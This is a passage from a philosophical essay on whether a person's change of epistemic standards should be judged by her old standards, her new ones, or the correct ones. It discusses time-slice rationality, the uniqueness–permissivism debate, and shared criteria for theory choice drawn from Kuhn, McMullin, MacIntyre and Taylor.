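Another argument for judging by the new standards, independent of the history of science, rests on the premise that norms of rationality apply only to a person's state at a particular time. If so, once Ruth has switched, her old standards are as irrelevant to what she should believe as a stranger's.

Hedden defends a view of this kind in *Time-Slice Rationality*. (A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment.) He claims that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time don't depend directly on the attitudes she has at other times. He also claims that when she works out what to believe, her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes play the same role as her beliefs about other people's. Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy*, likewise holds that what is rational for a person at a time depends only on her mental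 states at that time. Moss treats a person's rationality over time as derived from her rationality at each moment.

In one of Hedden's arguments, a teletransporter in New York scans a woman and vaporises her body, and exact duplicates of her appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original woman. Hedden thinks we can know what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe without settling this, because we only need to know what evidence she has. Conditionalization, by contrast, would tie her credences to the original woman's only if the two were the same person.

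Hedden takes another case from Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she comes by sea, the guardians replace her memory of the journey when she arrives, giving her a false memory of the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, she should be almost certain of her route on the way. Once she is inside, her credence that she came by the mountains should drop to 50%, because she would have the same apparent memory whichever way she had come. Under Conditionalization, she should stay almost certain, since she has learned nothing new about the route. Hedden concludes that what she ought to believe depends on her present mental state, not on her earlier certainty.

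A familiar objection is that people who break Conditionalization can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. When Ruth's credence in the unifying theory is 10%, she considers 10 cents a fair price for selling a ticket that pays $1 if the theory is true. When her credence is 70%, she considers 70 cents a fair price for buying the ticket back. If she makes both deals, she loses 60 cents whether or not the theory is true.

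Hedden answers this type of objection by pointing out that groups of people can lose money in the same way. If Ruth sold the ticket for 10 cents and a colleague with a credence of 70% bought it for 70, together they would be 60 cents poorer, and nobody would think that either had been irrational. Anyone who insists that the case is different when both traders are Ruth is assuming that time-slice rationality is false. One can add that a bookmaker could plan on this profit only if he knew beforehand which way Ruth would change, and Ruth didn't know that herself.

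Combined with standards permissivism, the view implies that Ruth's later beliefs should ultimately be judged by her new standards, but it doesn't settle whether her change of standards was justified. It therefore doesn't favour new standards as such.

Hedden himself prefers to combine it with uniqueness, the view that there is only one rational prior. He holds that a person's credences at any time should be the ones this prior assigns given her total evidence. Ruth's standards, old or new, would then have authority only if they were correct.

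He wants some way to criticise arbitrary switchers such as Fickle Frank, a physicist who goes through four interpretations of quantum mechanics in a single day. If uniqueness is true, Frank is wrong for most of the day. A permissivist can use another of Hedden's suggestions, that a person ought not to be disposed, or plan, to abandon her current credences for others. Frank plainly has that disposition. Ruth, who changed once and without planning to, needn't have had it. The suggestion also puts Nadia at fault when she decides to take a pill that will change her standards, but not when she wakes up with the new ones. These results all seem sensible.

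It is harder to say why the disposition is a fault, because if none of Frank's changes of mind is wrong, it is odd to criticise him for being prone to them. A natural explanation is that the changes themselves are irrational, but then there is a norm about change after all. Jennifer Carr defends such norms in *Don't Stop Believing*. She accepts that Conditionalization needs replacing, and proposes that people change their credences only in response to changes in their evidence. The traveller in Shangri-La can satisfy this rule, because she has lost evidence about her route. Frank violates it several times a day, and Ruth has violated it once.

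Podgorski similarly claims that norms govern processes of thought. In his reply, *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden accepts that there may be rational requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from more fundamental requirements on a person at a time. In Frank's case, the requirement on the process seems more fundamental, since the reason he shouldn't have the disposition is that he shouldn't make the changes. But a rule like Carr's is also open to objection, because it rules out any change of ultimate standards that doesn't respond to evidence, including one from terrible standards to excellent ones.

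### Converts who approve of bad changes

Any argument for judging by the new standards has to deal with Nadia's pill, which she would approve of afterwards whatever it did to her. She is about as likely to approve if the pill has made her judgement worse as if it has made it better, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her approval is almost no evidence either way. People do occasionally reject their new standards by those same standards, as when a new crystal gazer asks her crystal ball about her method and sees "No". But cult recruits and people successfully indoctrinated by a government approve of what happened to them.

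The time-slice view gives no grounds for objecting to how they got there. Hedden does say that a person who woke up from a blow to the head with exactly the right credences wouldn't hold them for the right reasons. But he thinks that holding a belief for the right reasons depends on facts such as the person's present dispositions, not on the belief's history, and a thorough indoctrinator will instil those dispositions too.

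Van Fraassen's requirement on successors might help here. Ward Jones's *Being Moved by a Way the World is Not* extends van Fraassen's problem beyond science, to cases such as a person who has trusted only modern Western medicine and comes to trust homeopathy. Few philosophers welcome that change, so it is a good test of the requirement.

The convert has to explain why conventional medicine has been so successful. Homeopaths have often said that conventional drugs suppress symptoms without curing the disease. That might explain a rash that fades and comes back, but not the fall in deaths from bacterial meningitis, which killed most of its victims before antibiotics and now kills only a minority of those who get treatment. If the convert counts survival as a success, she fails the requirement by her own standards. So the requirement excludes some conversions that approval alone would allow.

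This requirement excludes fewer changes of standards when the new standards include an excuse that fits any outcome. A member of a sect may say that outsiders' methods work because the devil allows it, to keep them from the truth. He could have explained any success this way, including successes that never happened. A physicist who uses γ can calculate how large Newton's error should be at each speed, and measurements that disagreed would count against the physicist's theory.

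One could insist on explanations like the physicist's, but someone would have to decide which explanations qualify. If the sect member decides by his new standards, an explanation that invokes the devil may satisfy him. If he has to use his old ones, the change is being judged by the old standards after all. To avoid both results, one would need criteria he accepted both before and after the change, such as the values Kuhn thought rival scientists share or the tests Alasdair MacIntyre proposed for rival traditions. But the new standards would then have no special authority.

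Some converts also meet the requirement without making excuses. Paul's believer agrees with the sceptic about electrons and train timetables, and can explain why he gets them right. In her view, his senses and reasoning are sound, and he lacks only the experience of God. If he converted, he could preserve every success he now claims. But a believer who became a sceptic could do much the same. She could explain, without supposing that her faith was true, why it had comforted her and made her kinder. When two sets of standards disagree only about matters on which neither side recognises the other's successes, people can meet the requirement by converting in either direction.

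A well-designed pill would also pass this test. Suppose later evidence has confirmed 40 of the 50 verdicts Nadia has reached in her life. If a pill made her reverse most of those verdicts, she would have to explain why the evidence had confirmed so many that she now rejects. But if it only made her trust a type of witness whose testimony nobody has ever been able to check, she would have nothing to explain, whether or not such witnesses tell the truth.

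### Closed-minded converts

Joshua DiPaolo argues in *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness* that converts may license themselves to be closed-minded. A person who has changed her mind about something most people never reconsider has some grounds for thinking herself open-minded, and she may feel that she has listened enough. She also thinks she already knows the other side because she used to be on it, so when an old friend raises an objection, she can say that she once found it convincing too.

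Meeting van Fraassen's requirement could make this worse. A convert who meets it has an explanation of why people with her old standards think as they do and where they go wrong. She may be tempted to apply that explanation to each critic instead of considering what the critic has said.

This also makes lasting approval less impressive than it seems. Being glad of a conversion after ten years normally counts for more than being glad after a week, because the convert has had time to run into difficulties. But the extra time adds little if she has spent it avoiding anyone who might point them out. Her approval counts for more if she has kept her old friends and still argues with them.

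Converts have one advantage, which is that they have used both sets of standards. Someone who has converted can say what it is like to reason as a believer, which Paul's sceptic can't do. But people convert in both directions. Suppose Ruth has a colleague who made the opposite change to hers, from caring most about unification to caring most about simplicity. Both have used both standards, and each prefers the one she ended up with. A student deciding which theory to believe might learn a lot by asking what changed their minds, but she would learn very little from hearing that both were glad they had changed.

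## The case for judging by the correct standards, whoever holds them

Ruth and her colleague can't both have improved, because each has moved to the standards the other gave up. Believers in uniqueness hold that there is a fact about which of them now weighs the evidence better, regardless of how pleased either is with the change.

If uniqueness is true, at most one set of standards is fully correct, and Ruth's switch was an improvement, a decline or a move from one error to another.

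A change from one wrong credence to another can still bring a person closer to the correct one. Suppose the correct credence in the unifying theory, given Ruth's measurements, is *r*. By the Brier formula, someone with that credence expects a different credence *q* to add (*r* − *q*)² to the error. If *r* is 0.5, Ruth's old credence of 0.1 adds 0.16 and her new credence of 0.7 adds 0.04, so the switch helped although she is still wrong. More generally, it helped if *r* is above 0.4 and did harm if *r* is below. This result doesn't depend on Ruth's own opinion of the switch, before or after she made it.

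### What uniqueness does and doesn't imply

Defenders of uniqueness claim that there is only one most reasonable response to the evidence. This would obviously be false if being rational only meant being consistent. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* (2016), give the example of someone who sees a forecast that strongly predicts rain, ignores it and expects a clear day. Her beliefs may be consistent, but they are unreasonable given what she has seen. Defenders of uniqueness can therefore agree that Ruth was consistent at 10% and is consistent at 70%.

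They can also agree that neither view is foolish. As Greco and Hedden point out, someone can fall short of the ideal without being comparable to a conspiracy theorist. On their view, nearly everyone falls short most of the time.

Ruth's case is still awkward for defenders of this view, because it is hard to believe that only one way of balancing simplicity against unification is right. They offer two replies. One is that only one balance is rational but it is indeterminate which, so it may also be indeterminate whether Ruth improved. The other is that the rational response is less precise than a single number. If every credence from 10% to 70% corresponds to a reasonable balance, perhaps Ruth should have an *imprecise credence* covering that whole range. Then she was wrong to settle on either 10% or, later, 70%.

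Uniqueness also concerns the state a person ends up in, not how she got there. Suppose a nervous speaker knows that confident people give good talks and unconfident people give poor ones. At first she should have no opinion about how hers will go. If she somehow becomes convinced that it will go well, her conviction is evidence that it will, so the conviction is then rational. The same is true if she becomes convinced that it will go badly. Greco and Hedden leave open whether either change would itself be rational. So even if Ruth now has the correct credence, she may have reached it in a way that deserves no credit.

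### Whether evidence can support both views

White's most direct argument for uniqueness is that a body of evidence can't support both a claim and its denial. *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2023), a debate written as a conversation, includes a version for credences. Someone who asks how likely rain is expects a single answer, and a forecaster who said the chance was both 40% and 60% would be talking nonsense.

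Smith gives the usual reply that evidence supports a claim only relative to some way of approaching the evidence. No forecaster has to announce both figures, because each has only one approach. This reply makes permissivism consistent, but it assumes what White denies, so the argument does little to support either side.

Titelbaum and Kopec offer an example in which ten people share the same evidence and judge a long series of hypotheses, each using a different method. Each time, nine of them agree and are right, while the tenth is wrong. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, and over the long run each person is wrong 10% of the time. It seems rational for each of them to believe what her own method recommends. If one of them adopted her neighbour's method, she would still be right 90% of the time, so the change is hard to describe as an improvement, a decline or a move between errors.

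As with Simpson's detectives, the example is weaker once the ten people compare notes, because any two who disagree should then suspend judgement. A defender of uniqueness can add that they never had exactly the same evidence. Greco and Hedden remark that once a person is aware of her initial judgement, the fact that she made it is part of her evidence. So someone who has just arrived at a hypothesis by a reliable method has evidence that her neighbour lacks.

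### What is good about rational standards

Horowitz's *Immoderately rational* (2013) begins with a company that offers, as a birthday present, to rearrange your little brother's brain so that from now on he will believe what his evidence supports. This sounds like a good present, and a theory of rationality ought to explain why. Pettigrew's *How permissive is rationality?* (2021) sets out Horowitz's argument that some permissivists can't explain why the present is good.

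If uniqueness is true, the explanation is that your brother will have the credences that are most accurate in expectation, calculated from the one rational point of view. An *extreme permissivist*, who accepts any credences that obey the laws of probability, can also give an explanation, because all such credences are immodest and no others are. But most permissivists are *moderate*: they allow more than one view but want to exclude someone who expects the future to be unlike the past, however consistent he is. They need some good feature that all the credences they permit have and all the others lack.

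Expected accuracy doesn't seem to be that feature. Suppose any credence from 0.6 to 0.8 is rational. Someone with credence 0.8 expects that moving to 0.81, which is irrational, would add 0.0001 to her error, and that moving to 0.7, which is rational, would add 0.01. If she cared only about her brother's accuracy, she would rather he had the irrational credence of 0.81 than the rational credence of 0.7.

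If rationality requires a guaranteed level of accuracy, it permits either only one view or some incoherent ones. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its denial has a total Brier error of 0.50 whether or not the claim is true, and no other credences guarantee an error that low. Requiring that guarantee therefore makes hers the only rational view. A looser limit permits several views, but some of them are incoherent, such as 0.5 for the claim and 0.55 for its denial.

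Pettigrew replies that a moderate can require both that no other credences are certain to be more accurate, which excludes incoherent ones, and that the worst possible error stays within a limit. With a limit of 0.72, the rational credences are exactly those from 0.4 to 0.6. He also defends expected accuracy by asking what everyone with rational credences agrees on. In the example where rational credences range from 0.6 to 0.8, they all expect 0.8 to be more accurate than 0.81. In general, for any credence outside the range, there is one inside it that everyone in the range expects to be more accurate. No credence inside the range has this defect, because the person who holds it expects it to be more accurate than any other.

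Pettigrew concedes that this last answer only postpones the problem, since it doesn't explain why anyone should care what people in the range prefer. He thinks the answer Horowitz gives for uniqueness has the same flaw, because accuracy as judged by the one rational view is worth having only if there is already something good about that view. Immodesty doesn't satisfy him either. He compares it to arrogance, which may be excusable in someone competent but is one more fault in someone incompetent.

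He himself suggests treating rationality as the absence of certain flaws, including an unreasonable attitude to epistemic risk. Kelly could say something similar about outright belief. If there are several defensible ways to balance finding truth against avoiding error, the permitted standards have something good in common even though they recommend different beliefs.

Moderates still have to say where the defensible balances stop. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* raises this as a separate objection, arguing that permissivists can't explain why the permitted range ends where it does. The demand is fair, but defenders of uniqueness face a similar one, and they usually accept that there may be no explanation of why one exact credence is rational and a slightly different one isn't.

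Schoenfield (2019) argues in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality* that uniqueness faces the harder question. In her story, prehistoric villagers call a belief "rotional" if it is consistent with the ways of forming beliefs that they expect to lead to accuracy, such as trusting experts and generalising from experience. These methods are too coarse to determine an exact credence for most claims. A missionary from 2017 arrives with pills that will give the villagers the uniquely rational credence in everything. The chief, who cares a great deal about accuracy, asks what the pills would add.

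The missionary can't promise that the rational credences will be closer to the truth, because rational people are sometimes badly misled. She argues instead that a perfectly rational person expects her own credences to be the most accurate, and since those are the rational ones, she expects the rational credences to be the most accurate. The chief replies that this follows only if the rational person knows which credences are rational. Someone can be sure that Superman flies without being sure that Clark Kent does. Likewise, a rational person with a credence of 0.6 may expect 0.6 to be the most accurate, but if she suspects that the rational credence is 0.55 or 0.65, she needn't expect the rational credence, whatever it is, to be the most accurate.

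Schoenfield assumes that what is rational for a person depends only on that person's state of mind, and that a rational person can be unsure what is rational. A defender of uniqueness could reject one of these assumptions, or insist that it is a basic fact that people should expect the rational credences to be accurate. Schoenfield doesn't rule out the last claim, but wants a reason to believe it.

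Her challenge matters most in cases like Ruth's. If someone gives up science for crystal gazing, we can explain the mistake without appealing to uniqueness, because we expect crystal gazing to produce inaccurate beliefs. Ruth moved between two standards that many people would consider equally likely to lead to the truth. If one of them is nevertheless *the* rational one, it isn't clear what Ruth gains by holding it.

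### Credences near the edge

A different argument concerns people who aren't sure which credences their evidence permits. Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, imagines a juror, Matt, whose evidence permits any credence in the defendant's guilt from 0.3 to 0.7. Matt can't work out these limits exactly, just as he couldn't judge the height of a distant tree to the nearest inch. He thinks the lowest permitted credence might be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

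| Matt's credence | If the lowest permitted credence is 0.2 | If it is 0.3 | If it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | permitted | permitted | not permitted |
| 0.4 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 0.5 | permitted | permitted | permitted |

A credence of 0.4 is permitted whenever 0.3 is, and also in one case where 0.3 isn't. Schultheis argues that it is irrational to risk having a credence that isn't permitted when a safer one is available, so Matt shouldn't have a credence of 0.3. But the example assumed that 0.3 was permitted. The same reasoning applies at the top of the range, and to any other range whose limits people can't locate exactly. She concludes that there can't be such ranges.

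The argument is a problem only for moderate permissivists. It doesn't affect uniqueness because, if only one credence is rational and Matt doesn't know which, none is perfectly safe. Nor does it affect extreme permissivism, because the permitted range has no uncertain limits.

A moderate might say that ideally rational people know exactly where the limits are. Schultheis replies that ideal reasoners would then have many options while ordinary people had far fewer, which is an odd result for a view whose appeal is that it is realistic about ordinary people. Alternatively, Matt could assume that he is near the middle of the range. At 0.3, he would think the range ran from about 0.1 to 0.5, while another juror at 0.7 would think it ran from about 0.5 to 0.9. But both know that people are sometimes near an edge, and that anyone who is will get the limits wrong by reasoning this way. Permissivists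 such as Stewart Cohen avoid the problem by denying that someone can rationally believe she is in a permissive case while she is in it. But then the jurors and palaeontologists who make permissivism attractive would have to stop believing that it applied to them.

Schoenfield's view suggests another reply, that Matt shouldn't move from 0.3 to 0.4 just to be sure of being rational, because by his own standards he expects the move to add 0.01 to his error. Schultheis answers with the example of Jill, who is very confident that her favourite basketball team will win the championship. A trusted friend tells her that she always overestimates the chances of things she wants. Jill can't dismiss the warning by saying that she expects her own credence to be the most accurate. Schoenfield herself accepts that people should revise their beliefs when they have reason to think them irrational.

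The comparison isn't perfect, though, because Jill's friend knows how her predictions have turned out, which is evidence about her accuracy, while Matt knows only that he can't locate a boundary. The comparison holds only if credences further inside the range tend to be more accurate, and a permissivist who thinks all the permitted credences are equally reasonable has no obvious reason to accept this.

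The argument also needs Matt to be completely certain that some credence is safe. *Uniqueness and Modesty* (Bradley 2021), a defence of permissivism, lists this as a separate premise. Suppose Matt thinks there is a 4% chance that he has misread the case and the permitted range is only 0.1 to 0.35, and divides the remaining 96% equally among the three possibilities in the table. Then 0.3 is permitted in one possibility where 0.5 isn't, so 0.5 is no longer at least as safe in every possibility. It is still safer overall, with a 96% chance of being permitted, compared with 68% for 0.3. Schultheis could argue from these chances, but a permissivist could ask why Matt should care more about them than about expected accuracy.

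If the argument works, it can justify a change that a person's old standards seem to forbid. Suppose Ruth had once thought the lowest permitted credence in the unifying theory was somewhere between 5% and 20%, and the highest was well above 70%. She would have had a reason to leave 10% without any new measurements, and she could have appreciated it at the time. But it would have supported moving to any credence safely inside the range, so it wouldn't have favored 70% over 20%, which was just as safe.

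### What calling people rational is for

Greco and Hedden, who defend uniqueness, follow the philosopher Edward Craig in suggesting that judgements of rationality help people decide whose opinions to adopt. If Ruth thinks that a colleague's view is rational, and she has no relevant evidence that he lacks, she should adopt it. But if permissivism is true, two colleagues with the same evidence might rationally have credences of 40% and 60%, and Ruth can't adopt both.

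On Schoenfield's view, Ruth should defer only to people who share her standards. Greco and Hedden object that she would then treat a rational colleague with different standards exactly as she treats an irrational one, by ignoring his opinion, so calling him rational would serve no purpose. This doesn't quite follow, because she might still trust him to have reasoned carefully, to change his mind when the evidence changed and to notice a mistake in her argument. Pettigrew argues in *What Is the Value of Rationality?* (2022) that the principle of deference on which Greco and Hedden's objection relies is false.

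Greco and Hedden's other argument starts from the idea that judging a belief rational in some situation means planning to hold it there. Even Robinson Crusoe, who has nobody to defer to, has to decide what he would believe if he found berries on his island. A permissivist who judged two conflicting beliefs rational in the same situation would have inconsistent plans. She could instead plan to believe whatever her standards supported at the time. But suppose she now thinks the Democrats will win an election that she has to bet on next week. If she planned to go along with any change in her standards, she would be planning to bet on the side she now expects to lose if her new standards favoured it.

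This gives her another reason to refuse a pill that would change her standards, but it doesn't show that her belief after taking it would be irrational. A permissivist can plan to keep her present standards while allowing that her later beliefs may be reasonable if the plan fails. She has to give up the idea that calling a belief rational always means planning to hold it, but she has little reason to accept that idea.

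Dogramaci and Horowitz think the purpose of calling beliefs rational is social. People can't check most of what others tell them, so it helps if everyone responds to evidence in the same way, and people encourage this by praising some beliefs as rational and criticising others. In the conversation with Schoenfield, they imagine two teachers on two mountains, one a permissivist and the other a believer in uniqueness, who give their students gold stars for rational beliefs. Both teachers have imprecise credences on many subjects. The permissivist gives a star for any credence within her range, but the believer in uniqueness says nothing, because she doesn't know which credence is correct. Years later a student returns with an opinion about life on other planets and no memory of the evidence. The permissivist has since settled on a precise way of reading such evidence, which may differ from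 the one she gave him a star for, so she can't trust his opinion.

Schoenfield replies that the permissivist could use three labels: "required", "irrational" and "permitted but not required". The permissivist would use the third whenever the other teacher stayed silent, and the students would learn the same lessons. Dogramaci and Horowitz answer that, if so, only the first two labels, which match their own, are useful. Schoenfield disagrees, because a person who is told that several views are permitted learns that her concern for truth leaves the choice open.

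Smith's more basic objection is that even if people would be better informed if they all talked as though uniqueness were true, it wouldn't follow that it is true. It might not even be better for everyone to reason alike, because a community that uses several methods is less likely to be misled by a single bad one. The objection seems decisive against treating the argument as a proof. At most, the argument gives people a reason to want shared standards, which could still be wrong.

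### Using the answer as advice

Suppose uniqueness is true, and Ruth believed it all along. When she was at 10%, she would have said that the correct standards favoured simplicity and that switching would be a mistake. Now she says that they favour unification and that switching was an improvement. If someone had advised her to adopt the correct standards, she would have thought she already had them.

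The advice has some content. Someone who believes in uniqueness can't treat a disagreement as a harmless difference between two reasonable people, so she has more reason to look for a mistake. Greco and Hedden describe a palaeontologist called Phil who favours one theory of the dinosaurs' extinction but thinks a rival theory is also rational. If he came to believe in uniqueness, they think he would probably become unsure which view was rational, and would let his credences reflect how likely each was to be the rational one. In the simplest version of this, if Ruth thought there was a 60% chance that 70% was the correct credence and a 40% chance that 10% was, she would adopt 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. But she can only use her own standards to estimate the 60% and the 40%. Before the switch, she might have reversed them and arrived at 0.34.

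In the conversation with Dogramaci and Horowitz, Schoenfield argues that believing in uniqueness makes no difference to such decisions. She imagines someone in Seattle with an imprecise credence of 0.4 to 0.7 in some claim. He learns that people who move to colder places tend to end up in the upper part of that range and people who move to warmer places in the lower part. If he cares only about accuracy, he has no reason to expect either move to make him less accurate, whether or not he believes exactly one credence is rational. Dogramaci and Horowitz largely agree. They think the two sides will deliberate and act in much the same way and differ mainly in how they describe and recommend beliefs.

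A true account of success often makes poor advice. An investor does well if she buys shares that go on to rise, and this is true even though nobody can follow it as an instruction. So the answer may be correct even if it doesn't tell people what to do, which is usually what they want to know when they ask which standards should decide. If assessing and advising are separate in this way, Ruth's switch may have been an improvement even though she had no good reason to make it at the time.

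This defence partly works. It lets us say that the landowner's standards are terrible and that a cult member's conversion was a mistake, even if both of them are satisfied.

The comparison with shares makes Ruth's switch look easier to assess than it is. Anyone can look up a share price a year later, and the investor has to accept it whatever theory she used to pick the shares, but there is nowhere to look up the correct balance between simplicity and unification. A historian of science who wanted to know whether Ruth had improved would have to weigh the two himself, and one who cared more about simplicity would reach the opposite verdict from one who cared more about unification. Each could believe in uniqueness and insist that he was applying the correct standards. So the people assessing Ruth's switch are in much the same position as she was.

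## Tests that both sets of standards accept

Two historians who disagree about simplicity and unification could still try to assess Ruth's switch using only the standards they share. For example, both presumably want theories to fit the measurements. If someone's standards before and after a change overlap enough, we might be able to use the shared ones to judge whether the change was an improvement, without establishing which full set is correct.

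### What scientists agree on

Thomas Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* answers critics who accused him of reducing the choice between scientific theories to "mob psychology". It argues that rival scientists share at least five criteria. A good theory is accurate, meaning its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It is consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It has broad scope, extending well beyond the facts it was meant to explain. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated. And it is fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to connections they hadn't noticed.

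Scientists can accept all five and still disagree, because the criteria are vague and often conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than 60 years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps assumed a stationary Earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only by one measure. He needed one circle per planet to account for the rough pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two, but calculating a planet's exact position took about as much work in either system.

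Even when both sides accept accuracy as a test, each side's theory can be more accurate about different things. Chemists choosing between two theories of combustion had to decide which of two successes mattered more. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do.

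Kuhn's definition of simplicity is close to what Ruth would call unification. So she could have said that she valued simplicity before and after her change, and a historian who looked only at her list of criteria would have missed the change.

If one theory is at least as good as its rival by every shared criterion and better by one, everyone who accepts those criteria should prefer it. Otherwise the choice depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Counting how many criteria favour each theory, instead of weighting them, can fail to pick a winner when there are three theories. Suppose accuracy ranks them A, B, C, scope ranks them B, C, A, and fruitfulness ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two criteria to one, so no theory beats both of the others.

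Samir Okasha generalised this difficulty using the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. He concluded that no rule meeting certain plausible conditions can turn the rankings into a single overall one. Marcoci and Nguyen (2019) reply in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice* that the threat disappears once one takes seriously the role Kuhn gave to subjective judgement. This may keep each scientist's choice rational, but only by relying on judgements that scientists don't necessarily share. Ruth has only two theories, so she can't run into a cycle. But counting criteria would treat them as equally important, and she changed her mind about their relative importance.

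### What lasts through a revolution

Some scientific revolutions leave much more common ground than others, as McMullin shows in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*. The discovery of X-rays upset physicists' expectations about their laboratory equipment, but physicists didn't argue about how to test whether the rays were real. Chemists had to rethink their whole field when they gave up phlogiston. Even so, Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier, who defended oxygen, seem to have judged theories by the same criteria, perhaps with different weights.

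The change from Aristotle's physics to Newton's went deeper because, over about a century and a half, it changed what people accepted as evidence for a claim about nature. Galileo's followers relied on measurement, mathematics and idealised cases in ways that Aristotelians considered illegitimate. McMullin suggests that science may have needed only one revolution this deep.

Kuhn thought that a short, vague list of criteria would survive nearly all such changes, and that the criteria change more slowly than the theories. If both changed equally fast, choosing a theory would amount to choosing criteria, and neither choice could justify the other. Larry Laudan and Dudley Shapere see no limit to how far the criteria might change. Even if they are right, scientists could justify each change by the criteria they kept, although the first and last scientists in the series might share few criteria.

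On McMullin's reading, Galileo began by criticising Aristotle's physics on its own terms. He then offered an alternative that was better by criteria an Aristotelian might be persuaded to accept, such as consistency and fit with observation. Someone convinced by these advantages would also have had a reason to adopt Galileo's other standards.

McMullin also suggests how scientists could argue about weights. He treats accurate prediction and explanation as the goals of science, and qualities such as unifying power as means to them. Anyone who doubts the value of simplicity can check how well preferring simple theories has worked in the past, or look for a reason why simple theories should predict or explain better. If Ruth values simplicity and unification only as means, her preferences are derived standards, and evidence can count for or against them.

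Shared tests are more helpful for prediction than for explanation. Kuhn thought the early choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy was a matter of taste. McMullin replies that Copernicus explained something Ptolemy had to assume. Venus and Mercury always appear near the Sun, as one would expect if they orbit it more closely than we do. Ptolemy stipulated that the centre of each planet's smaller circle stays on the line between the Earth and the Sun. But McMullin accepts that what counts as an explanation changes as theories change, so a committed Ptolemaic astronomer might not have felt anything was missing.

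### Failure by one's own standards

A person may also have to change her standards because they have failed by their own measure. MacIntyre's *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (1977) begins with everyday examples, such as a man who believes his colleagues value him highly and is suddenly fired. He judged his colleagues by the same signs he used to judge everyone else, so he must wonder what else he has misread.

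MacIntyre calls this an *epistemological crisis*. In his account, quoted in Corfield's *More about MacIntyre* (2006), the crisis ends when the person tells his story in a new way that explains both how he could sensibly have held his old beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly. In the process, he may revise his ideas about what makes a belief true or reasonable.

MacIntyre applies the same idea to traditions of thought. A tradition is in crisis when its members can no longer solve its problems by its own methods, and their attempts reveal new inconsistencies. If a rival tradition solves those problems and explains why the old methods were bound to fail, the members have a reason to switch that they can appreciate before they do so. *MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* points out that, on this account, converting from one tradition to another isn't always irrational.

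Van Fraassen says a new theory should explain its predecessor's successes, whereas MacIntyre says it should explain failures that the predecessor's supporters already admit, so the old standards have a real part in the decision. Suppose the landowner who ignores his servants has misjudged the harvest five years in a row and lost money each time, and then discovers that the servants were right every year. If he starts to listen to them, he can solve a problem he already had and explain his mistakes by his having dismissed the people who worked in the fields.

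Nadia's pill fails this test if nothing was wrong with her way of weighing testimony. Ruth's change also fails, since her preference for simplicity had caused her no trouble that she knew of.

A crisis shows that the old standards are inadequate, but not that the new ones are good. The man who lost his job might join a sect that offers a flattering explanation of why his old life went wrong. To guard against this, he would have to check whether the sect's methods help him judge people better, by a measure he already accepted. MacIntyre claims only that the new account is the best anyone has given so far, and he adds that people's ideas about what makes an account the best will also change. So people can use the old standards to establish that there was a failure, but they may judge the solution partly by the new ones.

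### Showing that a change was a gain

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Charles Taylor says he thinks philosophers expect common ground to settle too much. When people ask for "criteria" to settle a dispute, they want considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show who is right. Deep disputes seem to have none, but Taylor argues that one can still sometimes show that moving from one view to another is a gain and that moving back would be a loss.

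Aristotelians believed that a body keeps moving only while something moves it, so they tried for generations, without success, to find what pushed a cannonball after it left the cannon. According to later theories of inertia, a moving body needs nothing to keep it going. Someone who accepts this can explain both the cannonball's flight and the Aristotelians' failure, while an Aristotelian has no comparable account of Galileo's difficulties. Taylor grants that this argument still uses a shared criterion, because the Aristotelians knew they had a problem.

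He thinks the wider change from ancient to modern science is harder to justify. For Aristotle's followers, understanding nature meant grasping a meaningful order and finding one's place in it. For modern scientists, it is more like a mechanic's understanding of an engine. Modern technology impresses people who already hold the modern view of understanding. An Aristotelian could reply that technology has done nothing to help us live in harmony with the cosmos.

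If the two sides had debated before either had any results, Taylor says, neither could have won. But the Aristotelians had assumed that practical tinkerers would never find more than scattered tricks, so they couldn't explain how the new science became so successful. They also couldn't dismiss that success as irrelevant, because everyone relies on a connection between understanding things and being able to deal with them. On this view, common ground can be implicit, and people may recognise it only when results force them to. That helps justify the change in retrospect, but it would have been little use to someone choosing between the two sciences in 1600.

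The argument that relies least on criteria concerns steps that by their nature reduce error. A man walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant. He rubs his eyes, looks carefully and concludes that there definitely is one, with yellow polka dots. Beforehand, this conclusion would have been far less probable than his first impression, that there might or might not be an elephant. He trusts his second look anyway, because he knows that looking carefully corrects mistakes. Taylor says the same of Joe, who doubted that he loved Anne because he also resented her. Joe had assumed that nobody could feel both, and he became sure of his love when he saw that this assumption was confused. In both cases, the person trusts the new view because he knows that the step leading to it was an improvement, so he doesn't first have to show that the view itself is better.

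A convert can appeal to such a step only if she has identified it correctly. Her friends can check whether she has removed a contradiction or noticed a fact she had overlooked. They will find it harder to check that she has "cleared up a confusion", which a new member of a sect is also likely to say. Even the careful look at the elephant seems trustworthy partly because careful looks have been right before. Ruth can't use the argument unless she can point to something her earlier self had muddled or missed.

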